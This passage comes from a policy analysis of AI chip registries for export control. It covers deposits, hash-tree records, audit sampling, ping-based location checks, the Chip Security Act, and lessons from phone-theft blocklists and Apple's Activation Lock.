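These penalties would worry an established distributor that expects to buy more chips next year, but would have little effect on a shell company set up for one order. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that BIS finds it harder to penalise offenders with no presence in the United States.

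A refundable deposit could work without any new authority over foreign companies. The manufacturer would collect, say, 5% of the price of each new chip, and the registry would pay it back over five years to the chip's registered owner. For a $30,000 chip, that is $1,500, or $300 a year. A buyer would want the seller to report the sale, because otherwise the seller would keep getting the payments. If nobody claimed the money, officials would know which chips to look for.

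The deposit would do more to keep honest owners' records current than to stop smugglers. Someone who makes an extra $5,000 by smuggling a chip can afford to lose $1,500. A smuggler might also keep collecting the $300 after selling the chip to China, unless each claim required proof from the chip itself. The deposits would also tie up money for years. They would total $1.5 billion for a million chips, which would be harder on a new company than on an established one.

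### A fingerprint of the factory's records

nacicankaya suggests that an employee helping smugglers might edit TSMC's production database to hide which chips had gone missing, or that they had ever existed. As a remedy, nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of chip IDs and keep the list itself private. nacicankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC has such a list.

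The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a fixed-length number. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function it is impractical to find different data that gives the same one. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

Suppose a factory has made four chips, numbered 4471, 5208, 6133 and 7802. A toy hash function divides each number by 97 and keeps the remainder. To combine two hashes, it multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 5, adds the results, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The first two chips have hashes 9 and 67, which give 27 + 335 = 362, leaving a remainder of 71. The table shows the whole tree, and what happens if an employee later changes 6133 to 6134.

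| Level of the tree | Original record | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Four chips | 9, 67, 22, 42 | 9, 67, 23, 42 |
| Two pairs | 71, 82 | 71, 85 |
| Root | 41 | 56 |

If TSMC had published 41, anybody who recalculated the root from the altered list would get 56 and know that something had changed.

TSMC could also prove that a chip was on the list without revealing the other IDs. For 6133, it would give an inspector 42, the hash of the neighbouring ID, and 71, the hash of the other pair. The inspector would hash the chip's ID to get 22, combine it with 42 to get 82, and then combine 71 with 82 to get 41, which matches the published root. Doubling the list adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one chip among a million (about 2²⁰) takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

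The toy hash is easy to cheat, because chip 6230 also leaves a remainder of 22. A real hash has too many possible values for anyone to find a match by trying inputs at random. But chip IDs follow a pattern of lot, wafer and position, so an inspector who received a neighbour's hash could try likely IDs until one fitted. TSMC could prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

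The method is well proven and would cost very little. nacicankaya notes that the public logs of website security certificates use the same kind of tree and have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. TSMC would publish a new root with each batch of chips, without saying how many were in it. nacicankaya wants TSMC to start soon, because a root that predates a dispute is harder to dismiss as a product of political pressure.

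A root can reveal a change to the list, but it can't restore deleted entries, so TSMC would still need secure copies. It also can't show that the original list was complete. nacicankaya considers a false original list a contrived worry, since the factory would have had to hide chips before anyone had much reason to. The tree also records only which chips TSMC made, so officials would still need reports of each transfer to find out where the chips went.

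### How many chips to check

An audit uses the same arithmetic as a search for tampered chips. If a share *d* of the chips is missing, *n* random checks will find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If 1% are missing, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing, and hardly at all on the size of the registry. But a fixed number of smuggled chips is a smaller share of a larger registry, so detecting them takes more checks. CNAS wanted to detect the smuggling of 10,000 chips, enough for a large AI cluster, with 90% confidence. With a million exported chips, that takes 229 checks every six months, or about 460 a year. With ten million, the same 10,000 chips are 0.1% of the total, and detecting them takes nearly 5,000 checks a year.

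Smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates would be much easier to detect. If a registry of ten million chips had included the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate, 63 random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The calculation assumes that officials choose each chip separately. Suppose 100 companies hold equal numbers of chips and one of them has sold all its chips to China. Checking 300 chips from across the registry has a 95% chance of exposing it. If officials save on travel by visiting ten companies and checking 30 chips at each, they have only a 10% chance of visiting the company that sold its chips.

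This is one reason to have owners mail in the chips. Under the CNAS plan, BIS would pick IDs every two weeks, and owners would have to send those chips at short notice to one of about 30 US government trade offices. Staff there would scan each ID, look for tampering with a high-resolution camera, and send the chip back within a day or two. The deadline has to be too short for an owner to fetch the chip from China, and CNAS assumes that fetching it in time would be impractical or easy to detect.

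That assumption looks weak. CNAS proposes checking about one chip in 2,000 each year, so a smuggler who had sold 10,000 chips could expect about five requests a year. Sending five couriers, each with a chip in their hand luggage, would cost little. A chip in a rack of 72 is also harder to remove and post than a single card. Having the chip sign a challenge on the spot would leave the smuggler less time to fetch it, although they could still forward the challenge to China.

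#### When a dummy passes

The formula also assumes that an inspector who looks for a missing chip will notice that it is gone, but a dummy with the right sticker might pass the check. If a share *q* of the missing chips have dummies that pass, each check has only a *d*(1 − *q*) chance of revealing a missing chip. The table assumes that 1% of the chips are missing.

| Share of missing chips with a stand-in that passes | Chance that 300 checks expose one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
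|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| 90% | 26% | 2,995 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

The last row describes the situation of the inspectors who were shown dummy Super Micro servers. More visits of the same kind would have added to the false reassurance. BIS would do better to pay for 300 checks that authenticate the chip itself than for 3,000 that read a label.

Clerical errors can also cause false alarms. If clerks have entered the wrong holder for 0.5% of the chips, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one discrepancy even when nobody is smuggling. A single missing chip is therefore a reason to visit its owner, but weak evidence of a crime. Officials would learn more from the number of discrepancies, which would average about 1.5 in 300 checks from clerical errors alone and about 4.5 if smugglers had also diverted 1% of the chips.

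### What a correct registry still misses

Every entry in a registry could be accurate and the chips could still serve somebody who isn't supposed to have them.

#### Shell companies

A registry might correctly list a company in Kuala Lumpur as the owner of 100 chips without revealing who controls the company. Registrars could ask for the names of the company's real owners, as banks do, but a smuggler can pay somebody to pose as the owner.

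Exemptions for small buyers make this easier. Grunewald and Fist's draft notification rule applies only to transfers of more than 100 items in three months. A shell company could move 400 items a year without reporting any, and 25 companies could move 10,000. If the "item" is an eight-chip server, they could move 80,000 chips. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of up to eight chips, so a smuggler would need 1,250 separate purchases to get 10,000 chips. That limit is much better, but honest small buyers would have to file more reports.

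Inspections are more likely to catch larger front companies. In one of the two smuggling routes that Grunewald and Fist modelled, a real cloud company buys between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and sends 40% to 99% of them to China. Even at 40%, checking ten of its chips would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing, provided no dummy chip passed inspection. In the other route, many shell companies each buy a small number. By the time an inspector visits, there may be nobody at the address. The registry would still show who had sold them the chips, and a reseller whose customers keep disappearing would be worth investigating.

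#### Computing rented across borders

The draft by Grunewald and Fist would not cover remote rentals, because it leaves out leases and loans. Moving a leased chip to another address would still count as a change of location, but the chip does not move when a customer uses it over the internet.

The US rule of November 2026 deals with such rentals separately. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers customers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, so BIS needs to know who the customers and their owners are. BIS could use a chip registry to identify which data centres have enough chips to be worth asking about their customers, but it would have to get the customer lists from the cloud companies.

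Chips that reach China lawfully raise a similar problem. Under the 2026 licensing policy for H200s, exporters and buyers must provide lists of remote customers in countries of concern. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the Washington research group IAPS, argues that BIS has "almost zero leverage" over how companies use the chips once they are in China. A registry entry for such a chip would be correct on the day of export, but nobody outside China could easily check it after that.

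#### Old chips and chips made elsewhere

If a registry began in 2027, millions of chips would already be in use. Lawful owners could declare theirs, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors could count the chips in known data centres and install cameras to ensure that they stayed there. Buyers of smuggled chips would not declare them, and for several years an unregistered chip might be either a smuggled one or an old one that its lawful owner had never declared.

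A US registry would also leave out chips that Chinese companies design and make. Grunewald and Fist count Huawei's processors, some of them manufactured by the Chinese company SMIC, among China's main sources of AI computing power in 2024. Their absence doesn't matter for catching smuggled Nvidia chips, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the registry to estimate how large a model a Chinese company could train.

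#### Training with unregistered hardware

Developers could also combine registered and unregistered chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled a developer trying to avoid a proposed requirement to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The developer spreads the work over many small sites. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the groups exchange compressed updates and average them. These exchanges are so infrequent that an internet connection of 100 megabits per second is enough.

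In Rahman's model, 625 sites with 50 A100s each could match the computing power used to train Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. The hardware would cost about $441 million. Together, the sites would do about six and a half times as much computing as a single data centre would need. No one has tried this at such a scale, and the largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites used about one-eightieth as much computing power.

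This inefficiency is an argument for registering chips instead of clusters. Each of the 625 sites is too small to register, but together they contain 31,250 chips, which a chip registry would list however their owner arranged them. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against governments.

Older chips are again the weak point. Developers can mix different kinds of chips in one training run, so a company could register 8,000 new chips and add unregistered older ones that increase its total computing power by half. A regulator's estimate of the company's capacity based on the registry would then be a third below the true figure. Rahman expects this gap to last for the useful life of the chips already sold.

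### Privacy, cost and staff

A registry would show a government how many chips each company has. Competitors would like to have that information, and holding it would make the registry a target for spies. Allied governments might also dislike an American agency keeping records of sales between their own companies. Recording only data-centre chips and exempting small buyers could reduce these concerns. Gamers and most university laboratories would then have nothing to report, though the exemption for small buyers would also help shell companies. A hash tree of the registry would let a company prove a single entry to an auditor without showing its other holdings.

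None of the export-control designs requires owners to report what they compute, so owners would lose less privacy than under the training rules in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. But officials who know where the chips are could more easily add such rules later. Convergence Analysis counts this among the registry's benefits, though an owner who distrusts the government might see it as the main reason to object.

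The direct costs look modest. In 2023, CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $10.9 million a year with 500 inspections and $11.8 million with 5,000. Nearly all of that is fixed, mainly the cost of 33 staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, so the average cost per inspection would fall from about $22,000 to $2,400. A small pilot using existing BIS inspectors might cost less than $1 million. These figures are for chips that owners can post to inspectors for $50, so on-site inspections would cost more.

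Data-centre operators might complain about removing working chips for inspection. CNAS replies that they already replace far more chips because of faults. For every 2,000 chips, it expected about 100 failures a year and one inspection. Even at the 0.45% replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators would replace nine.

Staffing is a more serious objection. BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on buyers and shipments of all kinds in 2021, according to CNAS, so 5,000 chip inspections a year would be a large addition even if each took ten minutes. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist put the agency's budget at $191 million, with about $55 million going to export control enforcement, and noted that it reportedly employed only two Mandarin speakers a year earlier. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million. Convergence Analysis wrote in 2024 that a president could order BIS to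 set up a registry, but only Congress could provide more money for it.

Grunewald and Fist reply that BIS could begin without extra money by having companies email spreadsheets in a standard format. Large sellers already keep most of this information. They calculate that the full budget increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties for just 2,100 smuggled H100s a year. That works out to a penalty of about $58,000 a chip, which is plausible for an offender like Seagate, the American hard-drive maker that agreed to a $300 million penalty in 2023, but much less so for a foreign shell company that has already closed its bank account.

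## Deployed systems: reading identifiers and checking location remotely

Inspections are expensive and cover only a sample of chips. But most AI chips in use have a network connection, so a registry could query all of those chips remotely, as often as needed. Neither a serial number nor a signed reply reveals where a chip is. The leading method of verifying location measures how long a signed reply takes to arrive.

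### Timing a reply

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a challenge and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. An owner who wants to cheat can add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't remove the travel time. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS paper, therefore judged the method hard to falsify, though less precise than GPS.

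Suppose chip 4471 is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known location) in Singapore. The signal could make the round trip in 3 milliseconds, but with the usual delays the reply might take 8, which puts the chip within 800 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The 8-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, though it doesn't show which city the chip is in. With several landmark servers, the registry can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

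Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave towers might in theory cut the 26 milliseconds to about 17. A cautious registry would use this higher speed and treat a 10-millisecond reply as coming from within 1,500 km. At that speed, the 8-millisecond reply puts chip 4471 within 1,200 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, because network congestion could delay the reply from Kuala Lumpur to 30 milliseconds and set off a false alarm. The forum post *AI Compute Governance* raises this problem. The server can deal with brief congestion by sending a hundred challenges and keeping the fastest reply. One fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, because a chip in Shenzhen would be too slow every time.

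The method also works badly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could have come from China. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from a Washington think tank, warns that smugglers could place chips in these areas. But they would need a front company near the border, because a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur would still have to reply quickly to a server in Singapore.

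### Why the reply needs a signature

Timing locates the device that sends the reply, which may not be the chip the registry asked about. If the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur has sold chip 4471 to a buyer in Shenzhen, another chip in the company's racks can still report "4471" within 8 milliseconds.

With a device key, only chip 4471 can sign the challenge, and forwarding it to Shenzhen over fibre would delay the response by at least 26 milliseconds. The table shows what would happen under each of the company's options.

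| What replies from Kuala Lumpur | Serial number with timing | Signature without timing | Signature with timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another chip that reports "4471" | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A computer that forwards the challenge to chip 4471 in Shenzhen | Fails: too slow | Passes | Fails: too slow |
| A computer that holds a stolen copy of chip 4471's key | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last row shows why physically protecting the key matters so much. Tee and Happel developed their GPU fingerprints because someone with physical access might extract a key but would have more trouble moving a fingerprint to another device. Their method would need careful timing, though, because forwarding the challenge to Shenzhen could add as little as 0.026 seconds to a 2.9-second run, less than 1%. The registry would notice such a small delay only if runs without forwarding all took nearly the same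 time.

Researchers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey, 2026). This shows that the hardware can support the method, but not how many false alarms it would produce across a million chips on networks of varying quality.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software that could do part of this work. Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the tool could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

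Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool for customers. Since November 2026, however, computing providers in Southeast Asia have had to register with it if they want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The requirement is meant to give Nvidia another way to monitor where its chips are, as US officials grow more frustrated about smuggling through the region.

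This is a sensible use of Nvidia's commercial power, and it doesn't need a new law. A cloud company that wants official status has to accept the monitoring. But a shell company set up to smuggle one large order doesn't need that status, so the requirement gives it no reason to install anything.

A dishonest partner could also enrol only some of its chips. Suppose a company buys 5,000 chips, enrols 3,000 and sends the other 2,000 to China. Fleet Intelligence would show 3,000 chips working normally in Malaysia. Nvidia would have to compare the enrolled chips with the company's purchases to notice the missing 2,000, and it may not have a complete list of those purchases if the company bought through distributors. A registry of transfers would provide that list.

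Nvidia could also trust the reports more if each chip signed them. A smuggler could edit unsigned readings to include 2,000 chips that aren't there. If every report carried a fresh signature from the chip's device key, the smuggler would instead have to forward Nvidia's challenges to the chips in China, and Nvidia could look for the delay.

### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough comparison of ways to check a chip's location is *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explained the findings in his interview with Tavenner.

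They reviewed five categories of method. Three are inspections, in which officials visit the chips, have owners mail them in, or watch them over video. The fourth is inventory management tools, which owners use to keep count of their hardware. The fifth is geolocation, which covers three techniques. GPS-based methods use satellites, topology-based methods estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to, and ping-based methods time signals between the chip and trusted servers.

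CSET judged each method on four criteria: whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show why the security criterion is hard to meet. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, so a company that disliked remote checks could choose inspections.

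CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed, physical inspections and ping-based checks. For each scenario, it modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips the method would be expected to detect. Ping-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

That result is strikingly one-sided, probably in large part because an inspector has to travel to every site, whereas having a server query one more chip costs almost nothing. But the 10 million scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not trials, and they all omit any smuggling trick that the model leaves out. The result is good evidence that remote checks are cheaper under a wide range of conditions, but weaker evidence about how many smugglers they would catch.

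Feldgoise himself says that ping-based checks have "serious limitations", including that some export-controlled chips lack the necessary hardware and that a chip can lose its connection for innocent reasons. CSET's design relies on a chip's trusted execution environment, and R Street notes, citing CSET's own analysis, that not all controlled chips have one. CSET expects remote checks to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much.

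CSET treats inspections as a useful supplement to remote checks, especially for following up on what those checks find. Suppose a registry lists a million chips, and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them to China and switched off their reporting. If 2% of the other 990,000 are silent for ordinary reasons, such as repairs, the registry has about 29,800 silent chips, a third of them smuggled. Inspectors choosing at random from the silent chips would need only eight checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, compared with about 300 if they chose from the whole registry.

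### Where IAPS and CSET differ

In their report for IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that BIS or exporters could introduce within about a year. They reached much the same view of timing and physical visits. Visits are effective but labour-intensive, so they recommend reserving visits for high-risk exports. They would use timing as a first line of detection, because it is fairly cheap and works in almost real time, and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

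The two studies disagree about video inspections, which CSET rejected as insecure. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an owner could stage the scene or generate a false feed with AI, but they keep video as an option that takes fewer resources than a visit. They disagree mostly because CSET required a method to be secure before recommending it as a way for companies to comply, while Avellar and Grunewald were willing to include a weaker check if it made evasion more expensive. Given the dummy servers, CSET's stricter standard seems right for any check on which a sale depends. A video call could still be a cheap way to decide which warehouse to visit.

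Avellar and Grunewald also recommend that exporters use specialised platforms to search company filings for hidden links to restricted organisations, and compare a customer's stated use for the chips with its actual line of business. These checks could catch a shell company before it received any chips. But they work only before export, so they can't reveal what happens to the chips later, when remote checks become useful.

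Avellar and Grunewald return to the staffing problem at BIS throughout their report. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, and they expect even this to leave a gap. They suggest that exporters could do much of the checking themselves, or that BIS could accredit independent auditors, though no such accreditation exists yet. Independent auditors would be more credible, because an exporter has a conflict of interest when it checks its own customers.

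### Chips that can't reply

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that timing measurements reveal little about chips in transit or storage, before they are installed. This gap is serious because in the Super Micro case, remote checks would have had nothing to measure before the servers allegedly reached China.

The registry could set a deadline instead. If a buyer had to switch on each chip and have it pass a location check within 60 days, any chip that hadn't passed by then would be suspicious. Smugglers could still move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers before the deadline, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. But if the seller refused new orders while earlier chips were overdue, the deadline would at least stop the same buyer from continuing to order for another year and a half.

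Chips in transit require older methods. According to Semiconductor Engineering, companies sometimes had employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive and open to abuse. US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to go to China, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers work while the chips have no power, but they locate the box rather than the chips, so smugglers who repack their servers have a good opportunity to find the trackers or leave them behind.

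Some lawful data centres keep their machines off the internet ("air-gapped") for security, so a landmark server can't reach them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location verification, says such sites could have periodic on-site audits instead. That is reasonable for a few known facilities. But smugglers would also claim to be air-gapped if any buyer could, so the registry would need to approve each exemption and send an inspector.

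The owner of a smuggled chip can block the location challenges. Without a registry, officials wouldn't know which chip had stopped responding or whom to ask about it. IAPS's 2024 paper found that timing-based location checks work best together with a chip registry.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and which would make such checks compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version required advanced AI chips and the computers containing them to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, describes a further duty to tell the Commerce Department if an exported chip's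 location changes or differs from the one on its licence application.

As introduced, the bill also allowed, but did not require, the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of the covered chips, with the location and current end user of each. This record would effectively be a registry, and the duty to report changes of location would help keep it current.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The requirement would cover chips being exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad would not obviously need the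 mechanism until it changed hands.

The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's approved site and ping-based checks would both count. Newsroom America also lists company attestations, meaning a company's own statements about its chips rather than signatures from device keys. The Commerce Department would choose which option to require. If it accepted a customer's written assurance, the law would add little to the promises that Gigabyte relied on, but requiring signed and timed replies would be a real improvement.

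Rehman, who says the post is not deeply researched, identifies two weaknesses. The first is that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. This is a good point, given that the Super Micro defendants allegedly had time to make their dummies look real. The second is the one-year deadline, which is longer than the 2025 version's, although it is a maximum and Rehman hopes the Commerce Department will move faster.

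The bill's wording also limits what the department could demand. The techniques must be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, and the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". Manufacturers would therefore probably not have to redesign their chips, and the checks would rely on current hardware's device keys, which have known weaknesses.

The bill's prospects improved quickly at the end of 2026. Its sponsors wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Jim Banks said Huang's testimony that day had "made the case" for passing them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control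 law now* (2026).

The defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December would newly require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). As of 9 December 2026, it was not law. The House could vote within days, after which the bill would need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

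Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the same bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The ban would make location checks easier to interpret, because an H200 located in Shanghai may be there under a licence, but a new Blackwell chip located there during the ban would be strong evidence of smuggling.

### Objections on feasibility and cost

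The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia had also resisted the bill.

Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia had given him a different answer in private. He recalled that its representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone doesn't settle the matter, but his account is consistent with the H100 demonstration and with Nvidia's confirmation that Fleet Intelligence could indicate a chip's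 country. The requirement can fairly be called "new", but it is hard to believe that it is "infeasible" for chips that already sign attestation reports.

A stronger version of the objection concerns scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. According to R Street's account of the CSET study, a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers. That is a modest number, since a single large data centre contains thousands of servers. It would be harder to enrol the chips, keep the servers secure and investigate false alarms.

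R Street is more concerned about attacks on the network. Someone could flood the landmark servers with traffic until they stop working, or interfere with the delays they measure. Extra delay can make thousands of chips that are where they should be seem far away, though it can't make a chip in Shenzhen seem close to Singapore. If false alarms were frequent enough, officials might start to ignore alarms, which would help smugglers. The registry could reduce the risk by using several servers in each region and waiting a few days before treating a slow reply as suspicious.

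CSET compared three places to put the code that signs the location replies. Software would be the cheapest and least secure. Hardware would be the most secure, but manufacturers can't add it to chips they have already sold. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise, which R Street calls merely the least bad of the three. Even if that is true, firmware is still worth using unless it does more harm than having no location checks. R Street believes it might, because changing a chip's most protected code is risky. Fears of backdoors have also featured in the debate about the bill from the start.

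Cost is the weakest of the industry's objections. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a simple software-based timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or under a dollar a chip if spread over a million chips. A system that had to resist well-funded attackers would cost more, and follow-up inspections would add to the total, but even $100 a chip would be less than 1% of the price of an H100. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update would be enough for existing chips, and that even an imperfect check would help BIS decide where to send its few inspectors.

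Supporters also reply that the bill requires less than its critics suggest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that ping-based software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, and that operators already collect far more detailed data on each GPU, including its temperature and power use. Companies, rather than the government, would have to show that their chips were still in authorised places.

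None of these replies addresses Tech Policy Press's other objection, that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, so remote rental would escape these checks too. Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The system would verify the licence, which could name the permitted user as well as the place, before a chip could connect. The system could then stop chips from working as well as report on them, and the industry is likely to resist this far more strongly.

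## Other tagged goods: does marking items deter theft and smuggling?

Foster's licence, which would stop an unapproved chip from working, resembles a lock that Apple has put on iPhones since 2013. No AI chip registry has run long enough for anyone to measure whether it deters smugglers, but governments and companies have marked phones, cigarettes and military microchips for years, with mixed results. The phone lock is the best evidence that marking can deter crime, though thieves eventually found a way around it.

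### Blocklists for stolen phones

Every mobile phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI, which it sends to the network when switched on. The number belongs to the handset, so a thief can't change it by replacing the SIM card. The criminologist Graham Farrell explains in *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (2015) that when an owner reports a theft, the operator can add the IMEI to a blocklist and refuse to connect the handset. Operators have been able to share their lists through an international database since 1996.

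In theory, this is close to ideal, because the network reads the number routinely at almost no cost and the penalty doesn't require a police officer or a court. But GSMA, the mobile operators' association that runs the database, says in *Mobile Device Theft* (2025) that participating operators still receive theft reports for about 1% of their subscribers each year, a rate that has stayed steady. Blocking may still deter some theft, since phones have become much more valuable and thefts might have risen without it. GSMA has no comparison group to test this.

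The largest gap is abroad, since only 130 of about 800 operators worldwide take part. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Darren Scates of London's Metropolitan Police estimates that about 75% of the phones stolen in the city leave the country. About 28% go to Algeria and another 28% to China and Hong Kong. Gangs pay street thieves £300 to £400 for a phone that costs £1,000 or more new, so stolen phones remain valuable despite a British blocklist.

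A thief can also change the number. Farrell cites an estimate that 5% to 8% of the phones in use in Britain had altered IMEIs, years after Parliament made altering them a crime. To get past the blocklist, an altered phone has to use a number that belongs to a legitimate phone, so the same IMEI appears twice. Vodafone Ireland looked for such duplicates and blocked them. A chip registry could do the same if two chips reported the same number, but a smuggled chip that reports nothing wouldn't show up as a duplicate.

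Legitimate phone repairs made this fraud easier. GSMA says some countries, including China and Turkey, required a repaired phone to keep its original IMEI, so authorised repairers needed tools to rewrite the number. Organised criminals targeted service centres and manufacturers to steal these tools and the keys used to sign phone software. A serial number in a GPU board's firmware could have the same weakness, because someone who replaces a faulty board has a legitimate reason to rewrite the number.

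Colombia tried something closer to a chip registry. From 2011 it built a list of all lawfully acquired phones with their owners' names, alongside a blocklist. GSMA concludes that the scheme "failed to make a meaningful difference" to theft and made handsets harder to sell or transfer. GSMA isn't neutral, because its members had to pay for the scheme. But Fundación Karisma (2020), a Colombian digital rights group, analysed official and industry figures from 2012 to 2018 and also treated phone theft as unaffected. In 2025 the regulator, CRC, stopped requiring operators to block phones whose models it had not approved.

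### A lock that works abroad

With Apple's Activation Lock, a thief who erases a locked iPhone still can't set it up again without the owner's permission. Apple controls the check, so in principle the lock works equally well in every country, whether or not foreign operators cooperate.

Thefts and robberies of iPhones in San Francisco fell by 40% between 2013 and 2014, according to the first police figures, reported in CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*. But thefts and robberies of all kinds fell by 22%, so something else was reducing crime too. If iPhone thefts had followed the general trend, 78 out of every 100 would have remained, but only 60 did, which is 23% fewer. That 23% is a better estimate of the lock's effect than 40%, although it still includes the effect of anything else specific to iPhones.

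Some thieves may have switched brands. In New York, robberies involving Apple products fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 40%, FindLaw reports. Samsung didn't add a similar lock until April. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, objected that officials had published percentages without the underlying numbers. If there had been 1,000 Apple robberies and 100 Samsung thefts the year before, there would have been 190 fewer Apple robberies and 40 more Samsung thefts, a net drop of 150. With 1,000 of each, the total would have risen by 210.

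Results also varied between cities. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* reports that iPhone theft fell by only 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin, and rose by 32% in Seattle. San Francisco's district attorney suggested that thieves still risked stealing iPhones because older ones weren't locked by default and locked ones could be sold for parts.

About ten years later, the lock was no longer stopping many thieves. The Metropolitan Police gave Apple the details of 4,177 stolen iPhones. *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* reports that 70% had the lock on, yet 84% later connected to Apple's network, four-fifths of them overseas. Only 30 of every 100 phones were unlocked, so at least 54 of the 84 that reconnected must have been locked, which means at least 77% of the locked phones reconnected. Some may have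 connected without being fully usable, and the police were still working with Apple to understand the data.

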